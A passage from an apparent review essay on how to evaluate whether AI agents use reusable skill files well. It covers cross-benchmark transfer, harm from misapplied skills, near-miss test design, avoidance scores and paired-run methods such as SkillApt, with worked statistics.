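| DBBench (control) | −2.1 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| Success without a library | 40.6% | 61.1% | 51.5% |

Each clinical library helped on its own benchmark and on at least one other. The database skills, which served as the control, lowered the average on all three clinical targets, so the gains don't come merely from having a library in context.

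On FHIR-AgentBench, every skill library from another benchmark lowered the score, and the two clinical libraries did no better than the database one. Moll and colleagues attribute this to the interface. The skills from the MedAgentBench pair assume one way of calling tools, so an agent that follows them in FHIR-AgentBench produces malformed calls. The losses are no larger than the variation between training runs, so their exact size means little, but the explanation is specific and plausible. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the knowledge domain stayed the same and the physical context changed. AutoRefine tested roughly the reverse, a new subject with a familiar workflow, and its artifacts still helped. A suite that measures distance only by subject would therefore wrongly rank AutoRefine's tasks as the farther transfer.

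The matrix is also asymmetric. Skills from FHIR-AgentBench helped on the MedAgentBench pair, but skills from the pair hurt on FHIR-AgentBench, so a tester can't infer the effect in one direction from the effect in the other. Gains near the training domain also don't predict gains farther from it. GRASP accepts an edit to its library only after a trial on earlier tasks, and Moll and colleagues added the same check to five rival methods. All five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but their average change on types absent from training was −0.1 points.

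### Losses close to home

AutoRefine and GRASP both test an artifact before keeping it, so their matrices cover only artifacts that passed a test. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies skills that were not filtered this way. Six models attempted half of the tasks in each of five domains. Five models then each wrote one skill from each model's traces in each domain, and the harness added the skill to the instructions of the model that produced the traces for the other half of the tasks. This gives 150 combinations, all of them near transfer.

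In 37 of the 150 combinations (25%), the model did worse with the skill. The rate was 13% each for spreadsheets and software repair, and 47% in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent finds and moves objects. These rates overstate the harm, though, because only ten combinations lost three points or more, and the worst loss was 5.7. In ALFWorld the average gain was half a point, so ordinary variation between runs would push many results below zero.

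The effect of a skill depended on the model as well as the domain. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 performed better with each of the five skills made from its traces, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B performed worse with four of its five.

A quarter of these gains were negative within a single domain, while none of AutoRefine's 25 gains were negative, even though most crossed domains. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but ablations (reruns with one component removed) in the other two studies suggest that the filter explains much of the difference. Without the trial on earlier tasks, AutoRefine's success on travel planning fell by 16.11 points. When GRASP drafted one edit at a time and applied it unchecked, it scored 40.1% on MedAgentBench, about the same as with no skills.

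Skills written by human experts help much more on average. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 87 professional tasks with and without such skills on 18 combinations of model and harness, three times each. Average success rose 16.6 points with the skills, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, but success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with older ones because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current version, used here, shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of those have since been altered.

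The losses on those 13 tasks are small. Each task has 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successes, which could easily be chance. The traces are better evidence that some of the harm is real. When Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills, they found three recurring patterns:

- The skill prescribes a heavier process than the task needs.
- It displaces a better method that the agent would have used by default.
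- It directs the agent to a solver (a program for optimisation problems) that the agent can't debug.

They trace all three to skills that describe one correct process but don't include the limits of its use or a simpler alternative. Where that process would still give the right answer, the loss is negative transfer without misapplication.

The 16.6-point figure also comes from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills that agents wrote for themselves, after inspecting a task but before solving it, lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points on the three combinations tested.

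### When a template overrides the task

*SWE-Skills-Bench* reports a much smaller benefit. It tested 98 public software engineering skills, with ten requirements derived from each, and ran every requirement with and without the skill under four combinations of model and harness. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. A statistical test on each skill's ten requirements found that four skills helped, two harmed and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five significant results in either direction, so some of these six may be due to chance.

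The two largest effects are harder to dismiss. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the average by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, in line with the requirements, but only 20 of the 40 runs without the skill did. In the other 20, the agent wrote its own configuration loader, which often failed. A skill for asynchronous Python programming lowered the average by 17.0 points, with losses of similar size in all four combinations.

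In one case, a skill did harm on a task it seemed made for. The task required four reusable workflow files in a folder named `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder, `.github/workflows/`. With the skill, the agent copied the template, including the folder, and failed 14 of the 16 checks because the files were in the wrong place.

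The close match contributed to the error by giving the agent good reason to trust the template. Similar errors occurred in other runs. In 118 pairs of runs, the agent scored at least 50 points lower with the skill than without it. In 39 of those pairs, the agent's files were missing or in the wrong place in the run with the skill, but never in the run without it. The benchmark paper recommends that skills avoid fixed paths and values.

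The contrast with SkillsBench probably arises partly because SkillsBench selects tasks that need expert knowledge, while models already know a lot about software engineering. Within SkillsBench, software tasks gained 11.6 points, compared with 28.8 for natural science. A skill helps only if it leads the agent to do something it would otherwise leave out. For example, a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised one combination's score by 41.3 points because it led the agent to install the project's software and run the tests. The other three combinations usually did this anyway and showed no reliable gain.

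### The cost of finding the right skill

In most of these experiments, someone had already chosen the skill, but in ordinary use an agent has to pick it from a library. Liu and colleagues measured how the benefit changes as that choice gets harder. They started by placing SkillsBench's own skills directly in the agent's context. They then added irrelevant skills, made the agent search a large collection that included the right ones, and finally removed the right ones. The benefit shrank throughout, and in the hardest setting the success rate was close to the rate without skills.

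This seems to conflict with SkillsBench, where Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the task's skills and that many failures came later. But their agents had only a few task-specific skills to choose from. Finding the right skill in a large library is a serious obstacle. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test queries, found that even the best existing search model performed poorly.

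Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, propose a way to separate the two problems. They plan to run each task with no skill (∅), with a skill that a person has selected (S), and with a library from which the agent selects for itself (A). The overall gain then splits into two parts:

*P*(A) − *P*(∅) = [*P*(S) − *P*(∅)] + [*P*(A) − *P*(S)].

The first bracket is the value of the skill's content. The second is the effect of leaving the choice to the agent, which is normally negative. Dong and colleagues have published the design and four tasks but no results yet.

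Even this split does not explain the second bracket. A loss of ten points could come from missed use, where the agent overlooked the right skill and worked unaided, or from misapplication, where it loaded a wrong skill and followed it. A remedy for one can worsen the other.

### What a success rate leaves out

An average gain depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the refund shop has 1,000 orders, of which ten fall under the warranty rule. Without the skill, its agent handles 792 of the 990 ordinary orders and nine of the ten warranty orders correctly. With the skill, it handles 891 ordinary orders correctly but only one warranty order. Overall success rises from 80.1% to 89.2%, a gain of 9.1 points, even though success on warranty orders falls from 90% to 10%. If half of the orders had fallen under the warranty rule, with the same success rates for each type of order, the skill would have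 lowered overall success by 35 points.

SWE-Skills-Bench has a similar spread around its tiny average. The two runs differed by at least 50 points in 240 of its 3,920 pairs, with 122 gains and 118 losses. SWE-Skills-Bench ran each condition only once per pair, so some of these swings are due to chance, and a tester would need repeated runs to label individual tasks as helped or harmed.

Researchers who rely on gains already guard against this problem. GRASP tries each proposed edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, about half of which the agent had failed and half passed. Let *F* be the number of formerly failed tasks that the agent now passes, and *R* the number of formerly passed tasks that it now fails. *F*₀ and *R*₀ are the same counts for the current library. The system accepts an edit only if

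(*F* − *F*₀) − (*R* − *R*₀) > 0 and *R* ≤ *R*₀.

The first condition requires an average gain. The second rules out any edit that breaks more old successes than the current library does, however many failures it repairs. Removing this second condition lowered the MedAgentBench score by 7.0 points. AutoRefine's rule is stricter, because it rejects an artifact that loses even one success among the protected tasks. Neither rule can protect a type of task that the trial doesn't contain, such as a warranty order.

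A gain of zero is also hard to interpret. The agent may never have opened the artifact, or it may have followed it and got the same result it would have got anyway. In SWE-Skills-Bench, 69.2% of pairs of runs had identical outcomes, even though the harness loaded the full skill every time. In about half of those pairs, both runs passed every check, so the skill could not raise the score.

A capable model can misapply an artifact and recover without losing any score. Suppose an agent starts using refund-approval for the kettle, then notices the warranty in the order record and switches to a repair. It gets the same score as an agent that recognised the exception at the start, as in SkillEvolBench's expired-login task. An agent can also choose a valid procedure and still do worse, as with SkillsBench's heavy processes. Whether the artifact raises or lowers the score therefore doesn't reliably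 show whether the agent should have used it.

Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that users care about results, not about which file the agent opened. If the customer gets the right answer, opening a skill the agent didn't need wastes some tokens and a little time, and a tester can report both beside the success rate, as Dong and colleagues intend to do. If testers also lowered the score for opening the skill, an agent that looks disciplined might score higher than one that solves more tasks.

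The reply is strongest when the test and the later work use the same model and harness and have a similar mix of tasks. It weakens when any of these differs. In SWE-Skills-Bench, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the same model ran in a different harness, though many of those effects were small enough to be noise. The mix of tasks matters too, since a month without losses may mean only that no warranty orders came in.

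## Whether the agent leaves the artifact alone outside its scope

A second group of researchers directly scores whether the agent avoids using an artifact outside its scope. They count such use as an error even if the final answer is right, because the agent misjudged whether the artifact applied and may not recover next time. A shop that plans to let its agent issue refunds unsupervised would want to know whether the agent noticed the kettle's warranty at the start or only halfway through.

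Scoring restraint separately also solves the problem of the task mix. The tester can write as many out-of-scope tasks as the estimate needs, even though warranty orders make up only 1% of the shop's work. But the tasks have to be near misses, which are hard to write.

### Writing a near miss

The guidelines that Han and colleagues followed for Skill-Use require out-of-scope tasks to be "confusing rather than obviously irrelevant". A designer can get there by starting from an ordinary in-scope task and changing one fact. For refund-approval, the steps would be:

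1. Choose a condition on which the procedure depends. Refund-approval assumes that a refund is the first remedy the shop owes the customer.
2. Keep the topic and vocabulary. The in-scope request is "I bought this toaster nine days ago and I'd like my money back." The near miss is "I bought this kettle nine days ago and I'd like my money back."
3. Change the condition. The kettle's order record shows a warranty under which the shop must offer a repair first. The price and payment method are the same as for the toaster.
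4. Leave out any hint. If the request ended with "please don't treat this as an ordinary refund", the agent would only have to obey it. Han and colleagues call this reverse leakage and reject tasks that contain it.
5. Confirm that the procedure is not needed. The designer carries out the four refund steps by hand and checks that they give the wrong result, then checks that an agent without the skill can find the warranty rule and offer the repair.

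The suite should also include the toaster order. Without it, an agent that never opened refund-approval would look perfectly careful. To get both orders right, the agent has to find the one fact that distinguishes them.

The designer can also put the difference in the request itself. "How long does a refund take to reach my card?" uses the words of a refund request, but the customer wants information and there is nothing to approve. An agent can avoid this mistake by reading the request closely, which is not enough in the kettle case, so a suite should report the two kinds of near miss separately.

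### How well agents use skills that do apply

Skill-Use tests whether an agent uses a skill where it applies and leaves it alone where it doesn't. Han and colleagues selected 79 skills from a pool of 105,586 from public repositories, plus some from two earlier benchmarks. They then wrote the 177 in-scope tasks, each run in an isolated environment with real files.

To credit only behaviour that came from the skill, they used a masked-skill check. They hid the skill and asked whether a strong model would meet each requirement from the request and general practice alone. If it would, they dropped the requirement. For example, most models would limit how often clients can call a web service even without the skill. A skill might require a separate limit for each user instead of each internet address, and only that more precise choice would count.

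The benchmark has three measures. Trigger, *g*, is the 0-or-1 record of whether the agent opened the skill file. Compliance, *C*, is the weighted share of the skill's required actions that the agent carried out:

*C* = Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of requirement *i*, and φᵢ is 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not. Boundary, *B*, uses the same formula for the actions that the skill forbids, with φᵢ = 1 if the agent avoided the action. The combined score is

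SU = *g* [0.7*C* + 0.3*B*].

Suppose refund-approval had four equally weighted steps and one prohibition, against paying a refund to a different card. An agent that opened the skill, completed three of the steps and respected the prohibition would score 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. If it did the same without opening the skill, it would score zero.

Despite its name, Boundary does not measure whether the skill fits the task. On the kettle order, an agent that opened refund-approval and followed it exactly would score a perfect 1 even though it wrongly paid the refund. The combined score is meaningful only within a skill's scope, so evaluators need a separate measure of whether the agent avoids using the skill outside it.

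Han and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Trigger, Claude Code | SU, Claude Code | Trigger, Codex | SU, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.972 | 0.613 | 0.966 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.966 | 0.599 | 0.836 | 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.940 | 0.597 | 0.881 | 0.559 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.864 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.446 | 0.318 | 0.684 | 0.238 |
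| GLM-5.1 | 0.324 | 0.267 | 0.706 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.324 | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.379 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.337 | 0.190 | 0.706 | 0.374 |

The best score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. It opened the right skill on 97% of tasks, so it lost most of its points by skipping steps afterwards. GLM-5.1, by contrast, opened the skill on only 32% of tasks in the same harness, but when it did, its Compliance was 0.638, level with the best of the eight models.

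The harness had a large effect on how often models opened skills. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 opened the right skill about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 opened it equally often in both but followed it less closely in Codex. In another experiment, Han and colleagues put the whole skill in Codex's initial instructions instead of only its name and description. Models that had rarely triggered the skill then triggered it more often, but models that were already using it followed it no better. A measure of restraint will also depend on the harness, since a harness that leads a model to open skills more often can also lead it to open the wrong ones.

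The scores of single runs are noisy. When Han and colleagues had the same language model score 83 runs three times, the combined score for a run had a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging over many tasks removes most of this noise. In their sensitivity analysis, the Claude Code scores for Qwen3.6-Max, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are about 0.06 lower than in the main results, so small differences among the weaker models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Trigger avoids the scoring noise because a program reads it from the log.

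Agents that followed the skill closely tended to complete more of the task. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task with no skill library. Agents completed less of the task than they did without the library when the combined score was below about 0.5, and more when it was above. Han and colleagues suggest that a half-followed procedure commits the agent to a method that it then abandons. This is plausible, but anything that makes a run go badly will lower both the combined score and task completion, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause.

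Han and colleagues varied the size of the skill library, installing 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, always including the right one. Performance dropped between one skill and ten, then changed little. Almost all of the loss came from runs in which the agent opened no skill. With ten or more installed, it opened a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs. However, they chose the extra skills at random, so few of them would have resembled the task. A shop's library might hold refund-approval alongside skills for warranty claims and disputed payments, which an agent would confuse much more easily.

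### Fifty-three tasks that don't need the skill

To test restraint, Han and colleagues ran six models in Claude Code on their 53 out-of-scope tasks. The avoidance score is the share of out-of-scope tasks on which the agent does not invoke the target skill:

avoidance = 1 − (tasks on which the agent invoked the skill) / 53.

Han and colleagues show the six scores only as points on a chart, but they also list every task on which the models differed, so the gaps can be estimated. All six models made the same choice on 44 tasks. On the other nine, Claude Opus 4.7 opened the skill seven times, GPT-5.5 six or seven times, GLM-5.1 once or twice, and the remaining three models never. (Two counts are uncertain because the list names two models for one task but counts only one.) Claude Opus 4.7's avoidance score was therefore 13 percentage points below that of those three models. Every model opened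 the skill on some of the 44 tasks, so no model had a perfect score, and Claude Opus 4.7's must have been below 46/53, or 87%.

The errors came mostly from overlap in topic. Every model left the skill alone when the request contained a clear sign that it didn't apply, such as the name of a different software framework. But all of them also opened it for some requests to write a document on the skill's subject, which didn't require the procedure. The models split on nine tasks, including release notes, an inventory note and a market overview. These errors resemble opening refund-approval to explain how long refunds take. None of the descriptions suggests a hidden exception like the kettle's warranty.

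Across the six models, the rank correlation between avoidance and the in-scope combined score was negative, so models that used skills well tended to be worse at leaving them alone. Han and colleagues conclude that the two abilities depend on separate judgements. However, a single tendency to open skills would produce the same pattern. It would lower the avoidance score and raise the in-scope score, which is zero whenever the agent doesn't open the skill. GLM-5.1, for example, looks restrained on the 53 tasks, but it also failed to open the skill on two-thirds of the tasks that needed it. With only six models, a rank correlation would also have to be stronger than about −0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

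Fifty-three tasks leave wide uncertainty about any one model's score. If a model's avoidance is *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 53, the margin of error is 0.108, or about 11 points, so an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate from 69% to 91%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 250 tasks.

Comparisons between models are more precise because all six faced the same tasks. Compared with each of the three models that opened the skill least often, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently on seven tasks, and it opened the skill in all seven. If both models in a pair were equally likely to open it, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 1.6%. The gap is therefore probably real for tasks of this kind, although near misses written by a different team might lead different models to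 open the skill.

### Relatives of the avoidance score

Before skills existed, researchers tested whether models would leave irrelevant tools alone. A tool, or function, is a program that the model can call. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) includes a category for this called irrelevance detection. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as covering cases where none of the available functions is relevant to the request, and the model should either explain this or answer without calling one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reproduces an item in which the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function calculates body mass index from weight and height.

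The shared word "height" makes this a mild near miss, and many of the remaining errors come from such overlaps. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 240 irrelevance items. The models made 17, 11 and 6 errors, and each time the function they called shared part of its name or parameters with the request. For example, one model called a function that searches for lawsuits when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

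Training can weaken this restraint. *Hammer* (2024) found that small models fine-tuned to select the right function became worse at recognising when none fitted. The remedy was to add 7,500 training examples in which the correct function was removed from the available functions and the right answer was an empty list. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model scored 75.0% on irrelevance detection after training only on cases where a tool on the right topic was also the right tool. Adding near misses to its training raised the score to 89.6%, about the level before any of this training, but the model then handled confirmation less well with unfamiliar tools. An agent that learns when to use its skills from tasks on which they always apply could develop the same problem.

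BFCL remains in use, but its single irrelevance score can't distinguish declining a tool from declining the task. A model that calculates the triangle's area itself and one that replies that it has no suitable tool both pass. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) separates the two. Depending on the question, the correct action is to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't answer the question. Answering directly corresponds to declining the artifact, and saying that the tools can't answer corresponds to declining the task. The models tested had considerable room for improvement. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) has since used the benchmark's 3,652 multiple-choice questions and 300 questions scored by a language model to study how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool.

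The idea of testing both inside and outside a scope came from work on model editing, which corrects what a model has learned without fully retraining it. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Eric Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, a system that stores corrections outside the model. A classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored correction. If it does, a second model answers using the correction. Otherwise, the original model answers. Suppose the correction is that the shop now accepts returns for 45 days. "Can I send this back after 40 days?" is in scope despite its different wording, while "How long is the warranty?" is a near miss that falls outside the scope. SERAC is now mainly of historical interest for agents because its corrections are short facts or instructions, whereas a skill's scope can depend on something the agent discovers only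 during the task.

A mathematical version of the test uses procedures from the model's own memory. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 competition problems in two ways. The simple version can still be solved by the original method. The hard version looks similar, but the original method no longer works, as in Luchins's ninth puzzle. Models did clearly worse on the hard versions, and some of their errors came from applying the familiar method without checking that it still worked. The rest of the drop is harder to interpret because the hard versions also need more difficult mathematics. The models tested are now old, but the pairing is still a good design for skill tests because the simple version shows whether unfamiliar wording alone causes failures.

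Developers now use a small version of the avoidance test when they write skills. The Agent Skills guide recommends writing about 20 prompts, half that should trigger the skill and half that should not, and running each one three times. A prompt that should not trigger the skill passes if the agent opens the skill in fewer than half of the runs. The developer revises the skill's description using about 60% of the prompts and uses the rest to check that the revised description works on wording it wasn't tuned for.

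OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* recommends 10 to 20 prompts. Its example skill creates a new demonstration app using the web tools React and Tailwind, and its negative example is the prompt "Add Tailwind styling to my existing React app". An agent that chose the skill by topic alone would build a new app instead of changing the user's existing one.

Lists of this size can catch a badly worded description, but they don't measure how often an agent misapplies the skill. An agent that opens the skill on a near miss 30% of the time would pass the three-run test on that prompt 78% of the time. Anthropic's skill-creator automates the process. Anthropic reports better triggering on five of its six public document skills but gives no error rates. An NVIDIA tool generates both positive and negative cases. agent-exam's *Trigger evals*, the documentation for a testing tool,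 warns of bias when one author writes every prompt. This is a particular problem for near misses, because the skill's author is likely to think only of the exceptions they already know.

### Opening a skill and relying on it

The avoidance score depends on where the test's author decides a skill's scope ends, and that boundary can be uncertain. For example, the Agent Skills guide uses a request to update the formulas in an Excel budget as a negative case for a CSV analysis skill. But the guide's improved description for such a skill covers Excel files that the user wants to "explore, transform, or visualize", and it lists adding calculated columns as a use. An agent with that description could reasonably open the skill for the Excel request, and the test would mark it wrong.

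The avoidance score also penalizes an agent that opens a file only to check whether it applies. Under progressive disclosure, reading the procedure may be the only way to find out. An agent that opens refund-approval, finds no step for warranties and offers a repair has been careful, but it fails just as an agent that paid the refund does.

Defenders of the score can answer the first complaint by choosing tasks whose labels can be tested. Anyone can confirm that the kettle is out of scope by carrying out the four steps and comparing the result with the warranty rule. The label is more a matter of opinion when the skill is merely unnecessary, as in Han and colleagues' 53 tasks. Several people could label those tasks independently and discard any they disagree on. The tasks on which all six models opened the skill should be rechecked first, because the models may share a weakness or the label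 may be too strict.

Opening a skill file uses tokens and can also affect later work, because the text stays in the context. In SWE-Skills-Bench, for example, a template led an agent to put its files in the wrong folder. But an agent that reads a procedure and rejects it has still made the right decision, so a test should record whether the agent opened the file separately from whether it relied on it.

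Skill-Use already provides most of the measures needed for this test. Its Compliance items are actions that a model would be unlikely to take without the skill, so an agent that performs them on an out-of-scope task is probably following the skill. Han and colleagues also count "sham triggers", runs in which the agent opened the skill but scored below 0.3 on Compliance. A sham trigger is a fault on an in-scope task, but on a near miss a careful agent should read the skill, see that it doesn't fit, and not follow it. A tester could therefore count misapplication only when the agent opens the skill and then carries out a substantial part of it, though the tester would need to check the 0.3 threshold against human judgements.

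For the kettle, the separate records would be:

| What the agent does | Opened the skill | Relied on it | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the warranty and offers a repair | No | No | Right |
| Reads refund-approval, sees that it has no warranty step, then offers a repair | Yes | No | Right |
| Follows refund-approval and pays the refund | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Pays the refund without reading any skill | No | No | Wrong |

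The avoidance score groups the second agent with the third and gives the fourth full marks. A reliance score correctly separates the second agent from the third, but the tester still needs the task result to find the fourth agent's mistake.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 842 tasks that each come from a different skill, scores whether the agent checks that the skill applies, but only as part of a criterion called Scope Control. That criterion also covers checking that the task is ready to start, staying within scope and resisting unsupported reasoning, so a low score on it could have several causes.

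Some skills make it hard to tell whether an agent relied on them. Most of refund-approval is ordinary good practice, so an agent might confirm the payment and the date without having read the skill. Only the $200 limit is specific enough to suggest that the agent used the file, and it could have taken even that from the shop's general policy. If the agent refunds the kettle after opening the skill, the log can show that it took the steps in the file, but not whether it would have paid the refund anyway.

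## Whether the same task goes better with the artifact than without it

A tester can run the same order again without the refund-approval skill to find out whether the agent would have refunded the kettle anyway. If the agent pays the refund in both runs, the skill made no difference to the result. If it offers a repair only when the skill is absent, the skill is the likely cause of the error.

A third group of researchers defines an artifact as applicable to a task when using it improves the outcome. Testing this requires a paired run, in which the agent does the task twice under the same conditions, once with the artifact and once without. A skill's description or a designer's label is not enough. The result may differ from a judgment based on scope. For example, a toaster order is within the scope of refund-approval, but if the agent handles toaster orders correctly without the skill,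 loading it only adds text to read, so on this view the skill does not apply.

### Four possible results of a pair

SkillApt, a system that Shuang Guo and colleagues present in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, uses past pairs to decide whether to load a skill. The quantity behind its decisions is the skill's marginal utility,

Δ(*z*, *m*) = E[*U*(*Y*₁) − *U*(*Y*₀) | *z*, *m*],

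where *z* is the task, *m* is the model, *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes with and without the skill, and *U* is the value of an outcome. E stands for the average over many runs, which matters because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

To collect pairs, Guo and colleagues took ten logic skills and ten medical-calculation skills, each with 20 questions that a benchmark had matched to it. For each skill, 12 questions supplied evidence and eight formed the test. GPT-5.6 Terra answered every question once with the skill's text in its context and once without. It answered directly and called no tools, so these tasks were much shorter than the ones agents usually face. The 240 evidence pairs fell into four cells:

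| With the skill | Without the skill | What the pair suggests | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The skill was unnecessary | 204 |
| Right | Wrong | The skill helped | 23 |
| Wrong | Right | The skill did harm | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | The skill was no help | 6 |

An agent that learns from its own work normally has only half of this table. If it loads the skill every time, it knows how often it succeeded with the skill and nothing else. Call the shares of the four cells π₁₁, π₁₀, π₀₁ and π₀₀, in the order of the table. The success record is then

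*s* = π₁₁ + π₁₀.

A paired record can instead give each task a value of 1 if the skill helped, 0 if it did harm and ½ if it made no difference. The average value is

*ȳ* = π₁₀ + ½(π₁₁ + π₀₀) = ½ + ½(π₁₀ − π₀₁),

where the second step uses the fact that the four shares add up to 1. This average is above ½ exactly when the skill helps more often than it harms. The success record is above ½ whenever the agent usually succeeds with the skill present, whatever it would have done alone. The two differ by ½(π₁₁ − π₀₀), so the success record is most misleading when most of the tasks are easy.

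In the evidence pairs, *s* is 227/240 = 0.946 and *ȳ* is 128/240 = 0.533. Anyone who saw only the success record would credit the skills with 227 successes, although the model got 204 of those questions right without them. The model answered 211 of the 240 questions correctly on its own, so a blank file would have had a success record of about 0.88.

### How SkillApt decides

When a new task arrives, SkillApt looks up past pairs for the same skill and model and picks the five whose questions are most similar in wording to the new one. It measures similarity, *w*, from the words and pairs of adjacent words that two questions share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each past pair has a value *y* of 1, ½ or 0, as above. The score for the new task is

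*p* = (0.5 + Σ *wy*) / (1 + Σ *w*),

and SkillApt loads the skill only if *p* is greater than 0.5. The extra 0.5 and 1 in the formula act as one imaginary past pair in which the skill made no difference. With no real evidence, *p* is exactly 0.5 and SkillApt leaves the skill alone.

Suppose a new refund order has similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to five past orders. The skill helped on the first, did harm on the fourth and made no difference to the others. Then Σ *wy* = 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.15 and Σ *w* = 2, so *p* = 1.65/3 = 0.55 and SkillApt loads the skill. If the skill had done harm on the first order and helped on the fourth, *p* would be 1.35/3 = 0.45 and SkillApt would leave it out.

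Pairs with no difference move the score towards 0.5 but never past it. The decision therefore depends only on whether the tasks where the skill helped have a greater total similarity to the new task than the tasks where it did harm. One helpful pair among four ties is enough to load the skill, even if the skill helped only by chance. SkillApt also uses only the words of the question. The requests about the toaster and the kettle use the same words, so it would treat them almost identically unless the order record were part of the question.

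### Equal success with far fewer skills loaded

For comparison, Guo and colleagues had the same model act as a zero-shot controller, which means that it read the task and the skill and decided whether to load the skill without seeing any past results. They also varied SkillApt's evidence and replaced its rule with other ones. These are the results on the 160 test questions, with the tokens that the model used to answer:

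| Policy | Success | Skill loaded | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 81.9% | 0% | 856 |
| Zero-shot controller | 91.3% | 98.8% | 1,812 |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% | 1,189 |
| SkillApt's rule with the success record only | 91.3% | 99.4% | 1,815 |
| All 12 past pairs, ignoring similarity | 90.6% | 40.0% | 1,322 |
| First five past pairs, ignoring similarity | 89.4% | 25.0% | 1,145 |
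| Logistic regression on the same pairs | 83.8% | 20.0% | 1,019 |

SkillApt and the controller both got 146 of the 160 questions right, but they loaded the skill on different questions. Without skills, the model got 131 right. The skills corrected 18 of its wrong answers and made three of its right answers wrong. The controller loaded the skill on all 21 of these questions, which gives 131 + 18 − 3 = 146. SkillApt loaded it on 15 of the 18 and on none of the three, which gives 131 + 15 = 146.

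The benchmark had matched each of the 160 questions to its skill, so a designer would have labelled them all as in scope. Under Skill-Use's Trigger measure, the controller would look almost perfect, and SkillApt would seem to fail to use a relevant skill three-quarters of the time. SkillApt does better on the third view because, in most of the cases where it left the skill out, the skill would have used more resources without improving the answer.

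The ablation with the success record shows that the error in *s* affects the system's decisions as well as its records. Almost every past run with a skill had succeeded, so almost every score came out above 0.5 and the system loaded nearly everything. Logistic regression, which fits one formula to all 20 skills, loaded skills too rarely, doing so on only four of the 18 questions where the skill helped. SkillApt also did better than a rival method that turned the same evidence into written limits.

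Ignoring similarity made little difference to success, and the results for individual skills suggest why. SkillApt never loaded 12 of the 20 skills and always loaded two, so its decision varied from question to question for only six. All 15 answers it gained came from five skills, nine of them from two. SkillApt mostly learned which skills this model needs, which is useful but different from recognising the particular tasks on which a generally good skill fails.

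The threshold of 0.5 was a sensible choice. At 0.4, SkillApt loaded the skill every time and had the same success rate as at 0.5. At 0.6, it loaded the skill on 10% of questions and success fell to 86.3%. It needed about six past pairs per skill to approach its final success rate, and with two it never loaded anything. When Guo and colleagues replayed the evidence in order, letting SkillApt learn from each pair only after deciding on it, its advantage over never loading grew from 2.5 points in the first four rounds to 6.25 in the last four. The advantage grew in 78% of 500 random orderings.

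The token savings exclude the tokens used to gather the evidence, about 640,000 for the 240 pairs. SkillApt saves about 620 tokens per question compared with loading the skill every time, so it would have to handle roughly 1,000 more questions, or 50 for each skill, to save that many. Compared with the controller, it would need only about 250 questions, because the controller uses 1,900 tokens on each decision.

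### New skills, another search and longer tasks

Three questions on which loading a skill does harm are too few to show that SkillApt avoids harm. A policy that loaded skills at random on 26% of questions would load none on those three about 40% of the time. The test questions were also new cases for familiar skills, with none from a distant domain and no deliberate near misses.

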